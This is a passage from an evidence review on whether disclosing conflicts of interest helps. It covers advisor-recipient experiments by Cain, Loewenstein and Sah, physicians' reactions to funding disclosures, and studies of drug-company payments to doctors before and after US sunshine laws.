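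Reputation is a less convincing remedy. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but their advisors had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. If they are right, competition doesn't do much to make disclosure itself work better.

### Refusing the conflict

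None of these experiments let advisors refuse the conflict, although in theory disclosure leads them to do so. Sah and Loewenstein repeated their dots experiment with that choice added. An advisor could accept the conflict and earn $10 if the recipient guessed at least 100 dots too high, or refuse it and earn $5 if the recipient guessed within 10 dots of the right number.

The share of advisors who accepted the conflict was 63% when they knew the recipient would not be told about it and 33% when they knew the recipient would. As a result, the average advice was about 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 dots too high with it. Disclosure also raised the share of recipients who guessed within 10 dots of the answer from 14% to 35%, and recipients' average earnings from $0.71 to $1.73.

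Advisors who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. Most of those who refused gave an ethical reason, so they don't seem to have been trying to win the recipient's trust to earn more. Among advisors who accepted the conflict, those who had to disclose it did not exaggerate more than those who did not. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel licensed to exaggerate only when they had no choice about the conflict. But only 17 advisors both accepted the conflict and disclosed it, too few to settle the question.

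In another version, 248 alumni of an American university acted as advisors. Among those who would not have to disclose the conflict, 39% accepted it, compared with 16% of those who would. Among those who could choose whether to disclose, 23% accepted it. Recipients in that last group learned when an advisor had chosen not to disclose, which made silence look suspicious. Voluntary disclosure would probably deter fewer advisors in ordinary life, where a patient may not notice that his doctor hasn't mentioned any payments.

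These are the best results for disclosure in the experimental literature. Disclosure worked because people prefer not to have to say that they are conflicted, and an advisor without a conflict has no reason to exaggerate. But the conflict was a bonus that these advisors could turn down without giving up anything else, and refusing it cost them only about $1.50 on average. Doctors can decline a drug company's dinners in much the same way, but for a surgeon, who can't decline to earn her living from surgery, a duty to disclose works more as it did in the coin experiment.

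Advisors may also keep the conflict but avoid having to disclose it. Cain warns that people will go to some expense to stay outside the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure rule. He mentions that Eliot Spitzer, who prosecuted several Wall Street firms, worried that stricter American disclosure rules had led some companies to set up in Europe instead.

### Whether the lying was too obvious

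Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure worked in three of the favourable studies because the experimenters made it unrealistically clear that the advisor was lying. A patient who learns that his doctor might be biased knows much less than one who learns that his doctor has lied to him before.

One of the three is an experiment by Koch and Schmidt, who found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients received feedback and advisors could build a reputation. The advisors knew the true value lay within a narrow range, and many suggested figures outside it. Recipients could see after each round that they had been lied to, which made a disclosure in the next round especially damning. Church and Kuang's advisors also knew a range, and anyone who strayed far outside it was plainly giving bad advice. In the coin experiment the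 range was $10 to $30, so even an advisor who suggested $24 for a jar worth $16 could claim an honest mistake.

Cain and Banker object that Sah's medical and financial settings differed in more than their norms. In some of her experiments, the medical advisors learned that the option they had an incentive to recommend was clearly worse for the recipient, while the financial advisors could plausibly believe in their own advice. The medical advisors may therefore have given less biased advice because they had no excuse, rather than because they were thinking about medical norms. When Sah removed the excuse from both settings, disclosure still reduced bias under medical norms. Cain and Banker reply that this shows only a fall in deliberate lying. They think most biased doctors aren't lying, since a doctor who took money from an opioid manufacturer could reasonably believe that the drugs were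 right for her patients' pain.

This is a fair criticism of experiments people use to defend disclosure in medicine, but it also applies to Cain's own. His advisors with a disclosed conflict suggested values above what they believed, by $7.10 for a jar and about $51,600 for a house. They could deny that they were lying, but most knew they were exaggerating. Cain and Banker concede that some of the earlier studies involved deliberate bias, but argue that what matters is whether the recipient could tell.

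The dots experiment supports that narrower claim. The advisors knew that exactly 409 dots were filled in, so they had no excuse for saying 500. Disclosure still made their advice much worse when they could not refuse the conflict, and the recipients had no way to check it. Knowing that she is lying is evidently not enough to restrain an advisor. Church and Kuang's advisors gave better advice when a recipient could penalize them for a bad figure.

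### When disclosure worsens advice and when it improves it

Disclosure is most likely to worsen advice when the advisor cannot give up the conflict, has room to exaggerate further, and faces no consequences for doing so. All three were true of the advisors in the coin and house experiments and in the first dots experiment. Cain points out that if advice is inflexible, or already as bad as it can get, disclosure can't make it worse, and the warning may help the recipient. A doctor who can only recommend a trial or not has less room to exaggerate than an advisor who can always name a higher price, though she can still describe the trial more enthusiastically.

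Advisors may exaggerate even more when they act in a group. Cain has no experiment on this, but he observes that if most advisors would exaggerate more after disclosing, groups that decide by majority vote will do so more often than individuals. If 70% of advisors would, and a firm picks committees of nine at random, a majority will favour exaggerating about nine times out of ten. If most advisors would not, groups will do so less often than individuals. A colleague can also argue that the client has been warned, which sounds more respectable than appealing to greed.

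The evidence that disclosure improves advice is strongest when the advisor can refuse the conflict before giving advice. It is weaker, but still worth taking seriously, for professionals trained to put clients first and for advisors whom recipients can punish. Cain also expects disclosure to help recipients who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers. Most patients and house buyers don't know this, and they may also feel pressure to follow the advice. In a 2010 press release, *A study of house prices*, he and his co-authors say that the benefits of disclosure may outweigh the risks if people can understand it and nobody treats it as a substitute for removing the conflict.

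These conditions come almost entirely from experiments on people who knew they were exaggerating. An advisor with a sincere but biased belief might react differently. She has no guilt for disclosure to relieve, so moral licensing should matter less. She might still exaggerate strategically, because, as Cain notes, an advisor may want to counteract a warning for the recipient's own good. The rheumatologist who honestly thinks the trial is best for her patient may worry that mentioning her fee will discourage him, and praise the trial more warmly to compensate. None of these experimenters tested advisors like her.

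## Disclosure experiments: what recipients do with the warning

Recipients in the coin experiment made some allowance for a disclosed conflict, but not enough. The conflict and its disclosure together raised the average suggestion by $7.68. Recipients guessed $6.02 below these suggestions, compared with $2.27 below the suggestions of advisors with no conflict. They therefore subtracted only an extra $3.75, about half of the increase.

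### Why warned people discount too little

Anchoring is part of the explanation. A recipient who reads the disclosure knows which way to adjust the advisor's figure, but he still starts from that figure, and Loewenstein and colleagues expect him to adjust too little.

The recipient also can't tell how large the bias is, as Cain argued, and the advisor may exaggerate more once she has disclosed her stake. Few patients or house buyers are likely to know this. Loewenstein and colleagues think that people who can't predict the bias may ignore the disclosure. They cite a study in which more than 90% of patients expressed little or no worry about drug companies' financial ties to researchers or their institutions.

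When recipients act on a warning, they differ widely in how much they reduce the advisor's estimate, which makes their guesses less accurate even when the average is right. Suppose a jar holds $16 and an advisor with a disclosed conflict suggests $24. If half the recipients take off nothing and the other half take off $16, the average guess is exactly right, but every guess is wrong by $8. This kind of variation probably explains why warned recipients earned so little in the coin experiment.

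### The burden of disclosure

Recipients who face their advisor in person consider more than getting the right answer. To study this, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public at a truck parked in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisors and recipients. Each recipient could roll one of two dice for a prize. Die A offered a $20 Amazon voucher, two $5 gift cards and some snacks, while the best prizes on die B were worth $5. When people chose without advice, 98% preferred die A.

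Advisors with a conflict would get a roll of their own only if the recipient chose die B. Each advisor wrote a recommendation on a form that listed all the prizes, handed it to the recipient and watched him choose. Some of the advisors with a conflict had to copy out a statement that they would gain if the recipient chose die B, and the others were told not to mention it.

Most advisors with a conflict recommended die B. Of the recipients who got this bad advice, 53% followed it when the conflict was hidden and 81% when the advisor had disclosed it. The disclosure lowered trust, since recipients who read it were less inclined to agree that the advisor had put their interests first. They were also less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the advisor and more uncomfortable about turning her down.

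Sah and her co-authors call this the burden of disclosure, the pressure a recipient feels to follow advice he trusts less once the advisor has revealed a stake in it. They think it has two sources. A recipient who learns that his advisor will gain if he picks die B may take this as a request and feel obliged to help, as a passer-by might when a beggar asks for money. He may also worry that refusing will look like an accusation. If a patient turns down a trial without knowing about the fee, his doctor will probably assume that he is cautious or happy with his present drug. Once she has mentioned the fee, she may take the same refusal as a sign that he thinks she is corrupt.

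The effect persisted when the researchers changed the task. With a top prize of $50, 36% of recipients followed the bad advice when the conflict was hidden and 82% when the advisor disclosed it. In another version, one prize on each die was known only to the advisor, which gave her some expertise, and the figures were 64% and 87%. Sah reports the same pattern for nonfinancial conflicts, and for disclosures that the advisor presented as voluntary or as compulsory.

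Recipients in these experiments stood to lose only a voucher, and a patient deciding about treatment for his joints might be less willing to follow advice out of politeness. Sah and colleagues answer that real advisors also have more to gain, so they will press harder, and that refusing is more awkward in a relationship that will continue. Both points are reasonable, but a $50 prize is too small to test them. The evidence about motives is also weaker than the evidence about choices, because recipients described their feelings after they had chosen, and someone who has just passed up the better die may prefer to think he was being helpful.

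In a test on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut, a man offered more than 250 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. He then let them swap the $5 for a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average of less than $5. According to Sah, 8% chose the lottery when he made no recommendation and 20% when he recommended it. When he recommended it and added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. Many said they did not want to imply that he was biased or deprive him of his bonus. The lottery cost them little on average, so some passengers may have seen choosing it as a cheap favour to a stranger.

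The burden does not always outweigh the distrust. Among people who imagined themselves as the rheumatologist's patient, the two reactions had opposite effects on their decisions. The outcome probably depends on how much the bad advice would harm the recipient and how hard it is to say no.

### Disclosure as a sign of expertise or candour

Disclosure sometimes increases trust. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that recipients may take it as a sign of honesty, or infer that a doctor paid by companies must be a leader in her field. The same could happen when an AI company's founder publicly admits to conflicting incentives.

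Sah and two colleagues analysed transcripts of more than 250 prostate cancer consultations at four American veterans' hospitals. Men usually hear the diagnosis from the surgeon who did the biopsy, and some surgeons add that, as surgeons, they are biased towards surgery. Before the consultations, men whose surgeons went on to say this were no keener on surgery than the other men. Six months later, 71% of the men whose surgeons had disclosed a bias had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the others.

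The surgeons had not been randomly assigned to mention their bias, however, and a surgeon may be more likely to mention it when recommending an operation, perhaps to a man he thinks would do well with one. Sah and her colleagues therefore ran a randomised experiment in which about 450 men of similar age and race watched videos of an actor playing a surgeon. Of the men who saw an extra clip in which he disclosed his bias, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The men who saw the disclosure also trusted his expertise more, which statistically accounted for the difference in choices.

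The experiment shows that the disclosure itself can push men towards surgery. But the 9-percentage-point difference is a fifth of the 45-point gap in the hospitals, so most of that gap probably had other causes, unless a real surgeon's disclosure is far more persuasive than an actor's. The wording may also have added to the effect. The researchers took it from a real consultation, and the line "I'm a surgeon so I know more about surgery than radiation" both discloses a bias and claims expertise.

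Sah suspected that trust rises when people barely register a disclosure and falls when they think about it. She and two colleagues tested this with a post from a popular blog by Carly, a recent graduate, who recommended a website for finding apartments. Some readers, all aged 18 to 24, saw a line in large bold type stating that the website had paid her for the review. They were more likely than readers who didn't see the line to say they would take her advice and share the post, and they rated her more trustworthy, especially in her expertise. Fewer than half of them remembered the disclosure.

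In a further experiment, the researchers asked some readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure. The post persuaded these readers less than it persuaded others who saw the disclosure, but often no less than it persuaded people who saw no disclosure. Only the readers who had to think about the payment saw Carly as more biased. This is good evidence that noticing matters, but a blog post about small apartments is very different from a medical consultation, and young readers may admire a blogger whom companies want to sponsor.

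### Doctors and reviewers who read research

Readers of a medical journal never meet the authors, so they can doubt them without embarrassment. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, asked 269 American internists to read summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, through features such as its size, blinding and dropout rate. They also varied whether the summary named a company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or nobody as the funder.

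Naming a company as the funder, rather than naming no funder, lowered the doctors' opinion of the trial's rigour (odds ratio 0.63), their confidence in its results (0.71) and their willingness to prescribe the drug (0.68). If half of the doctors would have prescribed a drug without funding information, an odds ratio of 0.68 means that about 40% would have prescribed it after reading that a company funded the trial. They were about half as willing to prescribe after a company-funded trial as after one funded by the NIH.

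Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down high-quality and low-quality company-funded trials by similar amounts. This worried him and his co-authors, who argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour (Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School, 2012). But NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) welcomed the doctors' scepticism.

The doctors' scepticism was more justified than Kesselheim and his co-authors allowed. Even a rigorous published trial can mislead when other trials go unpublished, and unpublished trials seem to explain much of the sponsorship effect Oostrom found. But a large, careful trial is less likely to get its result by chance. The doctors were probably right to discount every company trial, but they should have discounted the best ones less.

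Doctors may not discount like this at work. Those in the experiment knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, object that doctors in such studies often read several summaries in a row with different disclosures, which makes the funding stand out, and know they are supposed to distrust industry. In an earlier study where each participant saw only one summary, the disclosure had no effect.

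*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, the trial with general practitioners, found that disclosure had no large effect on their confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a randomised study in which Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Naming industry as the funder did not change how reliable or relevant they thought the results were, though they were more critical when the trial reported a positive outcome.

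John and colleagues tested disclosure on peer reviewers doing their normal work. For more than three years, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* randomly chose which reviewers would see authors' declarations of interest. The 838 reviewers who took part never learned the authors' names, and each manuscript in the main analysis had at least one reviewer who saw the declaration and one who didn't.

Reviewers rated each manuscript from 1 to 5. The average was 2.74 among those who saw the declarations and 2.70 among those who did not. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so reviewers who knew about the conflict gave slightly higher scores, though the difference could easily be chance. The journal's editors had earlier said that about 0.4 was the smallest difference that would change their decision on a paper, and the trial was large enough to rule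 out an effect of that size.

In a survey after submitting their reviews, reviewers said they thought conflicts of interest were important and strongly believed they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked what score they would have given in the other group, their answers were almost identical to their actual scores. Like the agents in Moore's company valuations, they were too confident they could handle bias.

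The trial is the best evidence on how experts use declarations, but it provides little evidence about company money. Authors counted as having a conflict if they answered yes to either of two broad questions about support and financial ties. Of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict, 115 involved commercial funding and 140 involved government funding, which few reviewers would find suspicious. Ratings of the commercially funded manuscripts were again nearly the same with and without the declaration (2.88 and 2.85), but the confidence interval is wide enough that the declaration could have lowered them by up to a quarter of a point.

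Reviewers may also not have known what to do with the information. John and colleagues note that there is no agreement on whether a reviewer who learns of a serious conflict should recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or ask for another expert. A reviewer who has found no fault with a paper has no obvious reason to take half a point off its score because one author gives paid talks.

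### When the advice was good

Disclosure can also lead people to distrust advice they should follow. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 participants, all with advisors who gave good advice. In the first, 374 people chose between two lotteries, one worth $17 on average and the other $13. The advisor always recommended the more valuable one, and she told some participants that she would get a $10 bonus if they chose it.

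Among participants who learned of the bonus, 33% wanted a different advisor for their next decision, compared with 14% of the others. They were also less likely to choose the better portfolio (85% against 93%). Disclosure made participants want to change advisors even when they could see every prize in both portfolios and so check that the advice was good. Sah and Feiler conclude that people were judging the advisor's character as well as her advice. They found that this penalty shrank when participants learned that the conflict came from something outside the advisor's control, such as how her firm paid its staff.

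Advisors who recommend against their own interest can gain trust by disclosing that interest. Sah and Feiler describe an emergency doctor who refused to scan a teenage girl's neck after a minor car accident, because she didn't need the scan and the radiation might give her cancer. Her father, a lawyer, threatened to complain. The doctor explained that doing the scan would have spared him the argument and earned him extra money.

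Participants in these portfolio experiments read their advice online, a setting Sah and Feiler chose to reduce the pressure to comply. Disclosure made them less likely to follow good advice, whereas in the dice experiments, where people received advice face to face, it made them more likely to follow bad advice. A disclosure reveals only that the advisor has a stake, and neither group used it to separate good advice from bad, even when they could see all the prizes.

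### What reduced the harm

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also tried to remove the pressure from the dice experiments while keeping the warning. In some versions, the researchers disclosed the conflict in the recipient's written instructions, so the advisor didn't have to. In others, the recipient decided after the advisor left, or chose in front of her but could change his mind once she was gone. The table gives the share of recipients who followed the advice to choose the worse die.

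| Change to the procedure | Advisor discloses and watches the choice | With the change | Conflict hidden, with the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers disclose the conflict | 84% | 52% | no such group |
| Researchers disclose it, and recipient knows the advisor is aware of this | 92% | 72% | no such group |
| Researchers disclose it, and recipient knows the advisor is unaware of this | 92% | 47% | no such group |
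| Recipient can change his mind in private | 88% | 50% | 28% |
| Recipient decides in private from the start | 88% | 59% | 15% |

Every change helped. Recipients' trust in the advice was about equally low whether the advisor or the researchers had disclosed the conflict, which suggests that the information lowered trust and the advisor's involvement created the pressure. The results are also evidence that recipients weren't simply being generous, because choosing die B helped the advisor just as much when she had left.

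The last column is less encouraging. Even when recipients decided in private, 59% followed the bad advice if the advisor had disclosed her conflict, compared with 15% if she had not. Some of the remaining pressure may have come from knowing that the advisor would find out later, when her reward did or didn't arrive. For recipients who could change their minds, the gap between 50% and 28% could be due to chance. Warned recipients did no better than unwarned ones in any of these comparisons. However, recipients in most of the experiments could see all the prizes, so they didn't need a warning to judge the dice. A warning might be more useful to someone who can't judge the options himself.

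Sah and her colleagues tested third-party disclosure on real patients in a pre-registered trial at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. The trial included about 1,900 patients at two outpatient clinics. Before their appointments, some patients received a letter from the hospital disclosing their doctor's financial relationship with industry if it was worth $20,000 or more. The letter also explained the risks and benefits of such relationships. Other patients received an ordinary appointment letter.

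After a single letter disclosing their doctor's conflict of interest, 57% of patients knew about it. But patients who were sent the letter trusted their doctor and the hospital as much as the other patients did, and they were no more likely to miss or cancel their appointment. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of their doctor.

Sah thinks patients wanted to keep trusting their doctors and so explained the conflict away. This fits Cain's point that patients rarely suspect their own doctor. It also fits a survey in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, which found that people trusted their own doctors more than the profession. The description of benefits may also have reassured patients. Either way, the warning changed almost nothing, even though the hospital had avoided the burden of disclosure by following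 most of Sah's advice. Patients might have acted on the warning if they could easily have switched to a doctor without a conflict, which is the change she recommends.

A second opinion is the remedy that would help most with discounting, because it gives the recipient another figure to compare with the first. In the fourth study in the paper that reported the house experiment, people who had advice from a single conflicted advisor took it more or less at face value, whether or not she had disclosed her conflict. When they had advice from two advisors and only one had a conflict, they gave the conflicted advice less weight. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that this worked only under four conditions:

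1. the recipient knew that the unbiased advice was unbiased;
2. he knew that the other advice came from someone with a conflict;
3. the conflicted advice was clearly biased;
4. he received both pieces of advice at the same time.

The third condition is the hardest to meet in ordinary life, because an expert with a sincere but biased belief usually gives advice that looks reasonable. The fourth rules out how most people get a second opinion, which is to look for one after hearing the first. Finding one also takes money and effort, and Sah cites research in which people trusted their first advisor more when a second opinion was costly.

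Prostate cancer should be a favourable case because it usually grows slowly, so a man has time to go home, think, and see a radiation oncologist as well as a surgeon. But a radiation oncologist has as much reason to favour radiation as a surgeon has to favour surgery, so neither can give him an unbiased opinion. He would do better with advice from a doctor who provides neither treatment, ideally before the surgeon has told him what to do.

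## Payments to doctors, before and after the law made them public

Between 2015 and 2017, 67% of American doctors received money or gifts from drug companies, according to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020). Most of these payments were meals, but companies also paid doctors to consult and give talks. Unlike most of the advisors in the experiments, doctors can refuse these payments. Since 2013, American companies have had to report them so that the government can publish them. This lets researchers look for changes in working doctors' behavior when their payments become public.

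### Payments and prescribing

Disclosure has something to correct only if payments influence doctors. Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, reviewed 36 studies that compared payments to doctors with what they prescribed. In 89 of the studies' 101 analyses, doctors who received payments prescribed more of the paying company's drug, more branded drugs or more expensive ones. This was true of every analysis in 30 studies. In the other six, some analyses showed the same pattern and some showed no clear difference.

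The agreement among these studies could be misleading because none of them assigned payments at random. Mitchell and colleagues judged 21 of the 36 to be at serious risk of bias. Companies choose whom to pay, and a sales representative may prefer to take lunch to a doctor who already likes the company's drug or has many patients who need it. That doctor would receive more lunches and write more prescriptions for the drug than other doctors even if the lunches had no effect.

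Mitchell and colleagues think payments probably cause some of the prescribing, for two reasons. Nine studies examined timing and found evidence that payments came before the extra prescriptions. Another 25 studies checked whether larger or more frequent payments went with more prescribing, and found that they did. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments to physicians associated with higher prescribing of 2 drug classes* (2016) gives an example from 306 American regions. Each additional payment, typically worth $13, went with 94 more days of treatment with blood thinners in the region and 107 more days of diabetes drugs. Ninety-four days is about three months of pills for one patient, so a lunch could plausibly have that effect.

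Neither pattern rules out that companies choose which doctors to pay based on how much they prescribe. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a 2026 review of painkiller prescribing, found the same link with the size of payments, but warned that companies may spend more on doctors who already prescribe more. Whether prescribing changes after a payment is better evidence, though a company that expects a doctor's practice to grow has reason to pay her before it does.

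Companies may also pay doctors who prescribe little. Penn LDI's *Why Your Doctor Shouldn't Accept That Sandwich* describes a study by Grennan and colleagues in which cardiologists who received meals prescribed 73% more of a cholesterol-lowering statin. Most of the increase came from cardiologists who had prescribed it at low or moderate rates, which suggests that the companies sought doctors with room to prescribe more. In that case the meals did change prescribing, but they might have much less effect on doctors whom no company had targeted.

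### Comparing changes with changes

Disclosure laws offer a better test because they apply to every doctor in a state, regardless of how companies view them. But prescribing changes for many reasons, such as an expiring patent or a new guideline, so a fall after a law takes effect is weak evidence that the law caused it. Researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among doctors covered by the law with the change among similar doctors who are not. The figures in this table are invented.

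| Branded prescriptions per doctor per month | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the new law | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Neighbouring state without it | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −6 |

Difference-in-differences estimates that the law reduced prescribing by 6, which is the first state's fall of 10 minus the fall of 4 in the state without the law. Looking only at the first state would attribute the whole fall of 10 to the law. Comparing the two states only after the law would give a gap of 16, but 10 of that existed before the law.

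This comparison gives the right answer only if prescribing in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether prescribing followed the same trend in both states before the law. They also often compare only counties on either side of a state border, where doctors and patients are more alike.

### Massachusetts in 2009

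In 2009 Massachusetts began requiring drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors, and the state published the data online in November 2010. In *Let the Sunshine In*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) used insurance claims to compare doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the border in Connecticut, New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. After the law, prescriptions for all three types of drug they studied (statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics) fell in Massachusetts relative to those across the border.

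Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020) quotes Sriram as saying that prescriptions fell by 46 to 54% for branded statins, 50 to 56% for branded antidepressants and 31 to 32% for branded antipsychotics.

Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, studied the same law with a wider set of 262 drugs in nine classes, prescribed by 5,730 doctors in Massachusetts and four other states over 48 months. They also found a significant fall in branded prescriptions, but other researchers cite their estimate as only 6.4%. The fall came mainly from doctors who had prescribed many branded drugs before the law, particularly drugs that companies had promoted with large sales forces.

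### The national law

Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010. The government proposed detailed rules in December 2011, companies had to start recording payments in August 2013, and the public could look them up from September 2014. The act covered the whole country, so no state without a law remained for comparison. In *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead used doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont as the comparison group for doctors just over the border in New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. Massachusetts and Vermont already had disclosure laws, so the national act changed less there.

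Among 1,249 doctors, new prescriptions for branded statins fell by 2.2% relative to the comparison group after the government proposed its rules, and by 7.3% after companies began recording payments. Nearly all of the fall came from the third of doctors whose patients' drugs had cost the most in 2011. Those doctors cut branded statins by about 15%.

The comparison has weaknesses. Li and colleagues had only 11 months of data from before the proposed rules, a short period for checking that prescribing in the two groups was following the same trend. Doctors in the newly covered states also wrote about four times as many branded statin prescriptions as those in the comparison states, so they had more to cut if insurers or others pressed them to. Reassuringly, Li and colleagues got similar results using all five states and matching doctors by their earlier prescribing. They also note that the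 national act may have slightly affected doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont, in which case they underestimated its effect.

The real fall in prescriptions may have been well over 7%. A typical doctor in the newly covered states wrote only 0.4 new branded statin prescriptions a month, and in many months she wrote none. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, as Guo's team had done. A fall of 7.3% from 1.4 is about 0.1, which is a quarter of 0.4. However, Li and colleagues report that a method that can handle zeros gave similar results.

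The same step may explain why accounts of the Massachusetts study differ so much. Li and colleagues cite Guo's estimate for branded statins as 11%, while the press account gives 46 to 54%. We can safely conclude that branded prescribing fell under both laws, but not that it halved.

### What happened to the payments

Prescribing could have fallen because doctors took less money, or because they kept the money and prescribed more carefully. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what companies paid before the law made them report it.

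*Mandatory Disclosure* (2019), by Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, uses payment records from twelve drug companies. The companies, most of them under legal settlements, had published their payments in every state between 2009 and 2011, a total of $316 million to 316,622 doctors. Massachusetts, Vermont and Minnesota had laws that made payments public. West Virginia, Maine, California and the District of Columbia had weaker laws and kept any data they collected confidential.

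Payments in states whose laws kept disclosures confidential looked no different from payments in states with no disclosure law. Where the laws made disclosures public, doctors who received less than $100 got smaller payments than their counterparts elsewhere, and those who received more than $100 got larger ones. Payments for meals and speaking fell, while payments for consulting rose.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that publicity embarrasses doctors, who then want more money to compensate. For example, a company might buy one doctor a $20 lunch, which brings in $40 of profit, and pay another $1,000 for consulting, which brings in $3,000. Suppose each doctor wants an extra $100 once the payments are public. Lunch would then cost the company $120, more than the $40 it brings in, so the company would stop buying it. The consultant would still bring in more than she costs,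 so the company would pay her $1,100.

HealthExec's *AIM: Sunshine laws dont change physician prescribing* describes an older study of payment disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia, which found little difference in how many branded statins and antidepressants doctors prescribed. Both states kept the data secret, so the study may show only that doctors have no reason to change when nobody can see their payments.

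The evidence on meals after the national act is similar. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) examined payments by four large companies from 2012 to 2019. In the states around Massachusetts, the average number of doctors receiving meals fell by about 890 a year relative to Massachusetts. The fall around Minnesota was almost the same. The number of doctors whose travel the companies paid for did not change significantly in the main analysis. Each comparison uses only 16 figures, one per side for each of eight years, so the results are suggestive at best.

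The most discouraging study is Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, which followed $100 million in payments from the makers of 16 brands of diabetes drug to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Monthly payments did not change significantly on average after the data went online. They may have risen for the more expensive drugs and among the doctors who prescribed most.

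The law may still have affected payments. Guo and colleagues measured what happened when the data went online, but companies and doctors had known this was coming since data collection began. If a doctor stopped accepting lunches in 2013, Guo and colleagues' estimate would not include that change. Chen and colleagues found that lunches became rarer and consulting fees grew, which could also leave the average unchanged.

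Large payments seem to continue after they are made public. Most American makers of hip and knee implants had to publish their payments under a 2007 settlement with the Department of Justice, so orthopaedic surgeons had years to get used to disclosure. Rhee, Stanic and Ross (2020), in *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons*, report that general payments to these surgeons, which exclude research funding and royalties, still rose from $97.1 million in 2014 to $110.2 million in 2017. Over the same years, other surgeons received about 9% more payments relative to orthopaedic surgeons, but the typical value of what they received fell by about 9%. Rhee and colleagues attribute these changes to the national act, but their data begin in 2014, after companies had started reporting, so they would have missed any immediate response.

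### Who reacted

Few patients used the information as lawmakers had hoped, and most didn't know it was public. *Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons' Financial Relationships With Industry* cites a national survey in which 9.8% of patients knew in 2014 that payment information was public, and 12.9% knew in 2016, two years after the government's website opened. Only 3.1% knew whether their own doctor had received anything. In Japan, companies in the main industry association have disclosed payments since 2013, but *Awareness and Perceptions among Members of a Japanese Cancer Patient Advocacy Group* reports that just 10 of 95 members of a cancer patients' group knew this. People who join such a group probably know more than most patients.

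Patients say they care about these payments when asked. In a survey of about 1,000 American adults in *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, 63.5% said that knowing about company-paid dinners and lectures was important in choosing a doctor. But the researchers had first told them that such benefits can lead doctors to prescribe a company's products, which may have raised the figure.

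The timing also counts against patients as the cause, because prescribing fell before they could see the payment data. Chao and Larkin detected a fall before Massachusetts released any data. In Li's study, branded statin prescriptions were already 10.9% below the comparison group in August 2014, the month before the national data came out, and changed little afterwards.

That leaves doctors and companies. Chen and colleagues think doctors were mainly responsible for the fall in payments, because companies also had to collect and report the data under the confidential laws, and payments did not fall there. This rules out the cost of paperwork as the explanation, but companies may still have cut payments to avoid embarrassment, since a public database exposes them as well as doctors. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, built a site from the companies' figures.

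If doctors were protecting their reputations, they may have overestimated the danger. *Act II of the Sunshine Act* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) argued that transparency would weaken companies' influence only if the public or somebody else penalised doctors who took the money, and that patients could do this only under conditions that were hard to meet. Disclosure seems to have produced a more general distrust. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, a survey of 1,388 adults, found that trust in their own doctors fell after the national data came out, whether or not they knew that their doctor had taken payments, so a doctor who stopped accepting lunches from companies would have got little credit for it.

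### Fewer prescriptions or better ones

A fall in branded prescribing looks like a success if patients got the same medicine more cheaply. None of these studies found a rise in generic prescriptions, which would be the clearest sign that they did.

Prescriptions for generics fell in Massachusetts too. The University of Michigan's *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* reported an early version of Guo's results, in which prescriptions for generic statins fell by 38 to 46%. Those percentages may be as doubtful as the ones for branded drugs, but the fall itself is informative because makers of generics don't usually pay doctors. Manchanda thought that doctors might be monitoring themselves so closely that they prescribed too little. By the time the paper came out, he and his colleagues were suggesting that doctors had been curbing overdiagnosis.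 The data fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for patients.

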